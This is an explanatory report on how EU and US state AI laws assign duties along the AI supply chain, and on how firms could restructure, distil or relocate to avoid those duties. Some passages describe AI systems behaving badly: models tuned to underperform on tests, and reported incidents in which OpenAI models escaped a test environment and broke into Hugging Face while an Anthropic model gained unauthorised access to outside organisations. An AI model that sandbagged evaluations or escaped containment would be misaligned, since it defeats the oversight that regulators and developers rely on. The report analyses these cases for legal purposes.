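# Where legal duties attach to an AI system and how firms restructure to escape them

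## Who can be made responsible for an AI system, and how a firm can move out of reach

AI regulation sets duties for the companies that make, sell and use artificial intelligence systems, from testing a model for dangerous abilities to keeping records or telling people that a machine is assessing them. Because an AI product usually involves more than one company, legislators have to choose a point of attachment, meaning the actor, product or measured quantity that determines who must comply. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses several at once, while American states and China have chosen differently. Every choice leaves firms some room to rearrange their products, contracts, training or location so that the duty falls on another firm or on nobody.

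### One hiring tool, four companies

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory trains a large language model. A second firm, the tuner, adapts the model to read CVs. A third, the vendor, builds a hiring tool on the adapted model and sells it under its own brand. An employer uses the tool to rank candidates, and one candidate never gets an interview. Chains this long are common. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a product with at least four contributors, not counting whoever supplied the computing power or the datasets.

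Training the model, which is the laboratory's step, is the expensive one. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, software feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts the next fragment (a token), and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, repeating this trillions of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

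Fine-tuning continues the laboratory's training on a much smaller set of examples, in this case CVs and past hiring decisions. It usually takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. The tuner could also use distillation, which means running many CVs through the laboratory's model, collecting the answers, and training a smaller model on them. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's skill with far fewer training operations of its own, which matters wherever legal duties depend on the number of operations.

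None of the four companies sees the whole chain. A firm tends to know only its own contract partners, a limit that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls the "accountability horizon", a term from Cobbe and colleagues. The employer knows the vendor but may not know whose model the product uses. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that when something goes wrong, the downstream firm can blame the model and the upstream firm can blame how its customer integrated it. Courts would struggle to assign responsibility afterwards. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) examines a similar chain of four companies and finds each one's share of a harm hard to prove. This is a good reason for a statute to name the responsible party in advance.

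### Four places to attach a duty

If the law places a duty on the developer, the company that trains the model, then the laboratory owes that duty whether or not anyone ever uses its model for hiring. US state laws use the term "developer", while EU law uses "provider". The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as anyone who develops a system or a model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name or trademark. The hiring chain therefore has at least two providers: the laboratory for the model, and the vendor for the tool, although the vendor trained nothing. The tuner is a downstream modifier, a company that changes a model made by someone else. Under Commission guidance, it becomes the provider of the modified model roughly when its own training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

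The double regime was a late addition. The Commission's original proposal covered AI systems, on the assumption that each had a particular purpose. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a think-tank paper supported by Amazon and Microsoft among others, recounts the argument that followed. Firms building systems said they could not be held responsible for risks inside the model. Model makers replied that the risks became real only once somebody put the model into a system. To keep the two sides from blaming each other, lawmakers wrote a separate set of duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks and go into many products.

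A law that puts duties on the deployer, the business or public body using the system under its own authority, covers the employer. The employer knows the vacancy and the candidates but usually cannot inspect the model, so the AI Act gives it lighter duties than the vendor, which is the provider. The employer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool and report serious incidents. Both sets of duties apply only if the tool is a high-risk system, the EU class for listed sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put CV-ranking tools in that class even where a recruiter makes the final decision. The guidelines are not binding, and the duties have not started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the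 timetable. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for hiring and the other listed uses apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, a rejected candidate can turn to data-protection and discrimination law, but not to this part of the Act.

An interface duty falls on whoever runs the product that the user sees, regardless of which model it uses. If a job candidate answers questions from a chatbot on a vendor's website, the vendor would have to disclose that the chatbot is a machine. If the chatbot is on the employer's careers page and under the employer's control, the duty could shift to the employer. If the tool instead ranks CVs in the background, an interface duty does little for the candidate, who has the most at stake but sees only an ordinary web form.

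Some duties apply only above a size threshold. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. California's threshold for a "frontier model" is 10^26 FLOP, and its heavier duties also depend on the developer's revenue. In the hiring chain, only the laboratory is likely to cross either threshold. If its model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, as in the arithmetic above, it falls just below the EU threshold and far below California's, so nobody in the chain owes the extra duties on the basis of training compute.

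*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives the usual defence of compute thresholds, which is that compute is a simple if imprecise proxy for capability, good enough to pick out models that deserve a closer look. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats any threshold as a compromise between what lawmakers worry about and what they can measure. Thresholds also become outdated as training methods change. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that thresholds written for the older way of training would have missed the early reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to a later stage of reinforcement learning. It proposes regulating companies instead of individual models. This would make it harder for a firm to escape regulation by redesigning one model, but the rules would depend more on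 where one company ends and another begins.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) offers an argument against placing every duty on one firm. Its game-theoretic model has a general-purpose producer and specialists who adapt its technology. Weak rules on the specialists alone can leave products less safe than no rules, because the producer can cut its own safety spending and rely on the specialists to reach the legal minimum. In the paper's illustration, this happens in two of three domains, and rules on both levels avoid it. The result is theoretical and depends on assumed preferences, so the two-in-three figure is not a forecast, but it supports the EU's choice to put duties on both laboratory and vendor. However, a firm can try to restructure so that it falls just outside each category the law adds.

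### Avoidance, evasion and gaps that nobody planned

A firm avoids a law by following its wording while defeating its purpose, and evades a law by breaking it. For example, a vendor is evading if it tells a regulator that its tool does not score candidates when it does. If the vendor instead moves the scoring into a separately sold add-on, hoping that neither part counts as a hiring system, it is trying to avoid the law. Its success depends on how the authority interprets the two parts together.

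A firm can fall outside a legal duty without restructuring to escape it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) examines companies that run advanced systems internally without releasing them to customers, for instance to analyse the behaviour of their own users. Legal frameworks differ widely on whether they cover such use. Where a duty applies only once a product is released, a laboratory that keeps its system in-house does not trigger it.

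It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a firm made a change to avoid a law or for ordinary business reasons. A firm that trains a smaller model may be saving money on chips, staying below a compute threshold, or both. The main test is whether the firm would have done the same without the law, and the evidence for that is usually circumstantial: the timing of a change, internal documents, or a product that differs only in the places where the law applies. A firm's own view that its actions are legal is not final. The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that, under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities can fine a provider that classified a system as lower-risk to get around the high-risk rules.

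### Three ways out of the AI Act

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) catalogues strategies that legal scholars call "avoision", which fall between avoidance and evasion. A strategy qualifies only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs against the Act's intent, and makes economic sense for the firm, for example by cutting compliance costs. The second condition is the hardest to apply, because the Act aims both to protect people and to promote innovation. A firm that picks a lightly regulated design can often claim to be serving one of those aims.

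They list three tiers of moves that look possible on paper, but their evidence is thin. When they wrote, they found "little documentation" of avoidance of the Act in practice, and no court had interpreted the Act. They argued largely by analogy with other industries.

The vendor benefits most from leaving the Act's scope entirely, because it then has no duties under the Act. It might place a recruiter between the model and the decision and argue that a tool which only advises lacks the autonomy to count legally as an "AI system". Or it might have the model tag each CV, use conventional software to sort the tags by fixed rules, and present the whole as a rule-based program. Yew and colleagues call this "reverse AI washing". The recruiter argument looks weak, because the Act's definition of an AI system expressly includes systems that generate recommendations, and under the Commission's draft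 guidelines human involvement doesn't affect whether a listed use is high-risk. At most, human involvement can help a provider show that the tool's task is narrow or preparatory and therefore exempt, but that exemption doesn't apply to any tool that profiles people.

A firm that moves into an exemption stays within the Act's subject matter but escapes some or all of the duties. The Act exempts systems and models made solely for scientific research and development, and the text does not clearly exclude commercial research. It also has exemptions for open-source releases but does not closely define what a free and open-source licence requires. Much of the worry is about competition, since a firm could claim the research exemption while keeping its results to itself. The open-source route is of little use to the hiring vendor because it does not cover high-risk systems. It is more useful to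 the laboratory, which can avoid part of its paperwork by publishing its model's parameters under an open licence, so long as the model does not carry systemic risk.

Moving to a lighter category reduces a firm's duties without removing them, and this tier includes the most varied moves. A laboratory could choose benchmarks on which its model looks unimpressive, tune the model to underperform in tests, or distil a small model from a large one to stay under 10^25 FLOP. A company selling to schools could present its product as a general-purpose model with education as one use among many. Firms could also trade roles. A provider can state a narrow intended purpose, the use that decides much of a system's legal class, so that any customer who goes beyond it takes over the provider's duties. The customer can give the model written instructions instead of fine-tuning it, and then argue that it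 has not made a substantial modification, which would make it the new provider.

The European Commission's later draft undercuts some of this. It treats a provider that presents its system as broadly applicable, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, as having included those uses, so the school product would fare badly. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help if the sales material promotes it. Trading roles looks more likely to work. In May 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on how responsibility passes along the chain, and the definition of substantial modification depends partly on what the original provider foresaw or planned, which gives that provider some control over where its customer's liability begins.

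### When restructuring pays

The third test, economic sense, can be written as an inequality. A firm that cares only about money restructures when

S > K + L + (p × F)

where S is the compliance cost it saves, K the cost of restructuring, L the revenue it loses by doing so, p the probability that an authority or court rejects the arrangement, and F the penalty if that happens. For lawful avoidance, p is not the chance of being caught hiding something. It is the chance that the firm's reading of the law turns out to be wrong.

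In a one-year example with invented figures, compliance would cost the hiring vendor €500,000. Splitting the tool in two would cost €150,000 in engineering and legal fees, and the vendor would lose €200,000 in revenue from customers who wanted a single product. The fine would be €5 million.

| Chance that the split fails | Expected penalty | Total cost of restructuring | Compliance cost saved | Cheaper choice |
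|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €100,000 | €450,000 | €500,000 | Restructure |
| 3% | €150,000 | €500,000 | €500,000 | Equal |
| 5% | €250,000 | €600,000 | €500,000 | Comply |

A firm that would accept a duty as a one-off may find it worth escaping if the duty looks permanent, because the firm would pay for the split once but for compliance every year. If the vendor's other figures recur annually, the break-even chance of a fine rises from 3% a year over one year to 5% a year over three, and approaches 6% as the planning period lengthens.

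Real figures are scarce. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 to bring a system into compliance and up to 17% added to development costs, compared with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. Those maximum fines apply to prohibited practices, and the maximums for breaching the high-risk rules are lower. Nobody has a good estimate of p, but it is the term regulators can change most easily, by publishing in advance which arrangements they will refuse to accept.

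### Splitting, modifying and moving

Three manoeuvres recur across the EU, American and Chinese rules. One is product splitting, which divides a product, model or company into parts that each fall outside a rule. The hiring vendor could sell a CV parser, a skills tagger and a sorting program as three products, each of which does too little to count as evaluating anybody. Under the draft EU guidelines, several AI systems whose joint output materially influences a decision about a person count as one system. But parts that are "genuinely separable" and do not feed into that decision keep their exemption, which leaves room to dispute what "separable" means. Whether splitting a company gets it under a revenue threshold depends on whether the law counts affiliates (companies under common control) together.

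A firm can use a modification exemption to avoid duties when it changes another company's model. Most laws need a threshold below which such changes create no new duties, because otherwise every small business that adjusted a chatbot would count as a model maker. A firm tuning a model can keep its changes below that threshold. If several firms do this in turn, the final model could be quite different from the one the original laboratory documented. Small changes do not by themselves show that a firm is trying to avoid duties, since they are also cheaper and most firms would make them under any law.

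A firm can move offshore by placing the company, its servers or the decision outside the territory where the law applies. For example, a vendor might run its hiring model outside the EU, have staff there read the rankings, and send only their shortlist to an employer in Europe. The AI Act applies to foreign providers when their system's output "is used in the Union", and according to its recitals, this rule is meant to prevent circumvention. The vendor would therefore have to argue that its staff, not the model, produced the shortlist. If that argument fails, the vendor must comply or stop serving European employers, which may lose it far more revenue than compliance would cost. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that states and companies must both weigh arbitrage, in which firms exploit differences between national rules, against fragmentation, and that this may push countries with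 similar interests to harmonise their rules in clubs.

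## The EU's duties on makers of general-purpose models and the one-third rule for fine-tuning

In the hiring chain, the laboratory owes duties under the AI Act because it put a language model on the EU market. How many it owes depends largely on the amount of computing used to make the model. That amount also decides whether the tuner, which adapted the model to read CVs, takes on duties of its own. The Act sets only one of the computing thresholds, and the others come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has committed to enforcing the Act as the guidelines interpret it. In May 2026 the Commission's publication page still listed only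 the July 2025 version.

### Duties on every general-purpose model

Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has four basic duties, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines. The provider must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises model makers, and give separate documents to firms that build the model into their own products. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training material. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, but none of these duties requires a provider to show that its model is safe.

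The Act defines a general-purpose model by its breadth, which is hard to measure, so the European Commission added an indicative criterion. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The Commission calculated the training compute of eight small models and found that it ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

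A laboratory gains little by keeping its training just under 10^23 FLOP, because a smaller model still qualifies as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The exception for larger models with narrow abilities is more attractive. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, nor are models that only play chess or forecast the weather. But relabelling a broad language model as a transcription tool would not exempt it, because the test is what the model can do competently.

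Contracting out the training does not move the duty either, since the company that releases the model under its own name is the provider. A developer also remains the provider when it uploads its model to somebody else's website. For consortia, the Commission says the provider is usually the coordinator but sometimes the consortium itself, which may give the partners some say in who carries the duty.

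### What counts towards 10^25

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider of a systemic-risk model must test it, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Laboratories reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the notice can be due before training has finished.

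The Act counts cumulative compute. The European Commission generally expects providers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities: the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data (training examples produced by a model) that is not publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100, including the discarded ones. If it starts from the parameters of an existing model, or merges several models, it adds the compute that went into those models.

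Providers can exclude from the total any compute used for safety tests, for generating publicly available synthetic data, or for failed experiments that taught their staff something but added nothing to the model. They can also exclude the compute used to train a large model from which they distil a smaller one, which matters a good deal to anyone building capable models below the threshold.

A provider can estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of training data, using the six-operations rule. Or it can multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. That share is uncertain. The Commission assumed 50% in its examples, and assuming 40% instead would lower an estimate by a fifth.

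The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A laboratory that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25 and still have met the standard. The provider must use its best judgement and document its assumptions, so deliberately understating the figure would be evasion. But for any model with an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, an outsider would struggle to tell a deliberately low estimate from an honest one.

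### Contesting the label, and designation below the line

A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may argue in its notification to the European Commission that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its most promising argument is that benchmark results or forecasts show the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have dealt with the risk, since the provider must still keep assessing and managing it. The systemic-risk duties continue while the Commission decides. If it agrees with the provider, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, but it can reverse its decision if the facts change or the provider's information turns out to be misleading.

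This route probably gets easier as the field advances, because the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. A laboratory that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP today has a better case than it would have had two years ago. The laboratory also has a reason to choose benchmarks on which the model does badly, a move that Yew and colleagues include in their catalogue.

The Commission can designate even a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It has had this power since August 2025 and can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The hiring laboratory's model, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, is an obvious candidate if it performs unusually well.

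Still, the timing favours a firm that stays below the line. A provider designated in this way owes the extra duties only from the day it hears of the decision, and it can ask for a reassessment after six months. A provider that crosses the line without notifying owes the duties from the moment of crossing and may be fined. In the inequality from the previous section, p, the chance that the authority rejects the arrangement, might be quite high for a strong model just below the line. But F, the penalty, is close to zero, because designation usually just means that the firm starts complying later than it otherwise would have. The main drawback of staying below the line is any loss in the model's quality.

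### When a modifier becomes a provider

Companies that fine-tune models need a different rule, because the Act does not specify when changing someone else's model makes a company the provider of the result. The European Commission thinks it should do so only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the change uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

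The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of text takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Under a single fixed threshold, a company adjusting a very large model could cross it with a modest amount of data, while one that thoroughly reworked a small model might not.

If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much compute went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. That threshold is 10^25 for systemic-risk models and 10^23 for the rest.

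| Original model | Modifier's line if it knows the original compute | Modifier's line if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP, no systemic risk | 6.7 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP, no systemic risk | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The substitute is almost always stricter than the real figure. In the hiring chain (the middle row), the tuner could use about ninety times more computing power if it knew the laboratory's number, but it is not guaranteed to get it. The European Commission lists computing resources in the documentation that a provider prepares for the AI Office, but not in the information that downstream firms receive. The tuner may have to negotiate for the figure, or work it out from the number of parameters and whatever it can learn about the training data.

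A firm that modifies a model beyond the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need cover only the data it added. This relief helps much less if the original was a systemic-risk model, because the modified version then counts as one too, and the firm must notify the Commission and take on the testing, risk and security duties. Crossing the threshold with such a model therefore takes the firm from having no duties as a model provider to having the heaviest set, which gives it a strong reason to stay just below it.

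### Why the laboratory's own retraining does not count as a new model

The law firm Orrick stresses in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that the one-third rule applies only to downstream companies. For the original provider, the European Commission treats everything after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, including work that others do on the provider's behalf. Laboratories distil, compress and merge their models so often that the Commission saw no clear way to separate one model from the next.

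This stops a laboratory from splitting its product by presenting a retrained version as a new model trained with little compute, and its later training adds to the running total. If the hiring laboratory used another 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train its 9 × 10^24 model, the model would cross the systemic-risk threshold.

The laboratory might instead hand the later training to a separate company. That fails if the company is acting on the laboratory's behalf. The Commission also considers who controls the parameters, so when a customer fine-tunes a model through the laboratory's online interface, the change may count as the laboratory's own. The guidelines contain no specific rule for affiliates, and whether training by a sister company with its own copy of the model counts as the laboratory's would depend on the facts.

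The one-model approach benefits laboratories with older models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies this grace period to a model's entire lifecycle. In principle, a laboratory could keep improving an old base model during the grace period, while a competitor that started a new one would have to comply immediately. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) found it unclear how companies that modify these older models are supposed to meet their duties before the original provider has to meet its own.

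### A modifier with 9 × 10^24 FLOP to spend

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A third of that is 10^25. Another company obtains the parameters and continues the training on 3 trillion tokens of its own:

6 × (5 × 10^11 parameters) × (3 × 10^12 tokens) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The modifier is below the one-third threshold, so it is presumably not a provider. Yet it has used 90 times the compute that would normally make a new model general-purpose, and as much as the hiring laboratory used for its entire model. A company that used the same compute to train a model from scratch would have to produce the documentation, the copyright policy and the training summary. The modifier stays below the threshold only if it knows or can estimate the original model's training compute. Otherwise, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^24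 FLOP, and the modifier is well above it.

If three unrelated companies do this in turn, each starting from the previous company's version, together they add 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 90% of the original compute. The guidelines contain no rule for adding up the compute of successive modifiers, so based on compute alone, none of the three is a provider.

It is also unclear what "the original model" means for the second company. If it means the laboratory's version, the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP for each company. If it means the version the company received, the threshold rises with each step. The second company would start from a model trained with 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP and could use up to 1.3 × 10^25 more. Three companies that each stayed just under a third would then multiply the total compute by almost (4/3)^3, or about 2.4.

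There is a related gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. If the tuner in the hiring chain uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP on the laboratory's model, the resulting model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, because the count includes the compute used to train any parameters the developer starts from. But on the figures alone, neither company has to notify anyone, since the tuner used less than a third of the original compute and the laboratory's own version is still below 10^25.

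The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that one of the companies had changed the model significantly. A company that spread its own project over several contractors would also remain the provider. Deliberately arranging a chain is therefore risky. The more likely problem is a chain of unrelated firms building on each other's releases, which can arise without any intention to avoid the law. Both kinds of chain are hypothetical for now, since the Commission says few modifications currently come near a third.

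### Why the line is so high

Many European businesses modify existing models rather than develop their own. A European Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* argued that those making only a small modification "should not be unduly burdened" with a model maker's obligations. The Commission's questions and answers put this more strongly than its guidelines, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass one third. A firm would be taking a risk if it relied on this wording, which makes one third seem like a firm boundary, because under the guidelines a change below one third can still make the firm a provider if the change is significant enough.

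Endal and colleagues, a group of compliance professionals, object that compute is a poor measure of what a modification does, because some changes take little computing and still alter a model's risks. They cite work by Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who class fine-tuning, distillation and changing a model's parameters to defeat its safeguards as substantial modifications. Endal and colleagues also expect many modifiers to have trouble measuring the compute at all.

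The objection is convincing about risk. A short round of fine-tuning that teaches a model to stop refusing dangerous requests poses more risk than a long one that teaches it Finnish, yet the long one is more likely to meet the one-third test because it uses more compute. Lowering the compute threshold would not fix this, because the Finnish model would still reach it first. The underlying test of significant change is a better safeguard in the current rules, but the Commission has left it vague.

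For systemic-risk models, some of the responsibility stays with the original provider. The Commission justifies the one-third line partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and allow for them in its own risk assessment. It can do this fairly well if customers fine-tune through its own interface, but much less well if it has published the model's parameters.

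Most businesses that build on a model do no training, so they never approach the one-third threshold. Endal and colleagues describe an IT services firm that sells chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4, adding only its own instructions and a search of the customer's documents. The firm concluded that it was not a model provider but decided to keep technical documentation anyway. They also describe Unique AI, a Swiss company that builds AI agents for banks and insurers. It took legal advice and classed itself, for most of its clients, as a distributor, because it leaves the underlying language model unchanged. Both are observed cases of firms working out their legal status rather than avoiding duties.

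### The open-source exemption

A provider that releases its model openly does not have to prepare the two sets of documents or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about its training data.

The European Commission has considerably tightened the Act's wording on open-source licences. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and the provider must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The provider may ask for credit and may require others to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also place proportionate restrictions on uses that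 pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

The Commission also counts indirect forms of payment. A provider loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and shows visitors paid advertising, or if it makes access depend on collecting personal data for anything other than security. It may still sell optional support or a premium version with more features. A company can therefore publish a basic model under the exemption and charge for a better one.

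The full set of duties still applies to the maker of an open model above 10^25 FLOP, or of a smaller one that the Commission has designated. For most laboratories, this makes the exemption a weak reason to restructure. It saves some paperwork but requires them to give the model away. A firm that wanted to publish its model anyway avoids that paperwork without changing its plans.

Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) makes a different criticism in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*: providers declare their own compliance, regulators cannot verify it, and developers outside the EU face no meaningful consequences. The claim about verification seems overstated for the licence itself, since anybody can read the terms and check whether the parameters are online. The point about foreign developers is stronger, because the exemption frees them from appointing an EU representative, who would otherwise be the authorities'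 first contact if something went wrong.

### Models that never leave the company

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which attributed the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model that existed only inside the company. The EU AI Act's model duties fall on companies that place a model on the market, and it is not obvious that OpenAI had done so with this one.

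*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary revised in May 2026, reviews the arguments and treats the question as open. The case against coverage rests on three passages. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(6) exempts models made solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service.

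The argument that the Act covers models used only inside a company starts from recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Under the Act's definitions, putting a system into service can include using it oneself. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) relies on this recital and reads Article 2(6) narrowly, so that a model with any purpose beyond scientific research loses the exemption. It also argues that the Article 2(8) exemption covers only work done before any deployment, even deployment inside the company. However, the definition of putting into service refers to own use "in the Union", which makes the argument weaker for a model whose only users are employees in California.

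The European Commission's guidelines take a middle position. They treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This would cover a model that screens a laboratory's European job applicants and, most likely, one that runs an essential part of its chatbot service. A model that only helps to design the next model is harder to classify. The laboratory would call this research, but a regulator could reply that the next model is a product and that this work is essential to making it. A model still being tested has the best claim to be exempt.

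The Commission's power over a model used internally also depends on whether the laboratory plans to release it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before launching it, according to Pistillo. The Commission dates a model's life from the start of the main training run and can require notification before training ends, so it has a much stronger basis for regulating a model planned for release than one the laboratory intends to keep in-house permanently.

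A laboratory could exploit this by keeping its strongest model to itself and selling weaker ones. This would be an expensive way to avoid some testing and reporting, because the laboratory would lose the revenue from its best product. The loss is smaller if the model is most valuable as a tool for the laboratory's own research, which is also where it is most doubtful that the duties apply. Keeping a model internal is not in itself evidence of avoidance.

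Incident reporting has a similar weakness. The AI Office understands serious incidents to include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's parameters. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty to report.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a company solely for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

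The first known use of these powers came in October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The request to OpenAI followed the Hugging Face incident, and the one to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had first reviewed documents the companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

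Lawyers disputed the Act's reach almost immediately, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The two incidents took place during testing, where the research exemptions are strongest. The Commission may still be able to apply the Act. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. According to the same report, formal proceedings would open in December 2026 or January 2027. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

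Both inquiries are about whether the Act covers what the companies were doing, and neither appears to depend on who the provider is. Each company was testing its own models, so no tuner or other downstream firm could have taken over the duty. A Commission decision or court ruling on these incidents could settle many questions about internal models, but it is unlikely to clarify much about the one-third rule, which matters only when a second company has changed the model.

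## California, New York and Illinois: training compute combined with company revenue

California, New York and Illinois regulate only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer can therefore avoid most of the duties by staying below either threshold. The laboratory in the hiring chain trained its model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, about one-eleventh of the compute threshold.

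Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first of the three states' laws, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois later copied most of its definitions, so its wording largely determines what legal duties a restructured company would have in all three states.

### Frontier developers and large frontier developers

Who must comply with the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) depends on three definitions. A foundation model is trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations count too, a laboratory can't avoid the threshold by switching number formats.

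A frontier developer is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of computing power on it. The definition seems to include intention so that it covers a laboratory from the start of a training run, before the total passes that threshold.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through other companies.

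Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

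| Duty in California | Frontier developer at or below $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report with each new or substantially modified frontier model it deploys | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | The same, plus summaries of its risk assessments |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
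| Misleading statements | Banned about catastrophic risk | Also banned about its own safety framework |
| Published safety framework | No | Yes, with a yearly review |
| Risk from models used internally | No regular reports | Summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |

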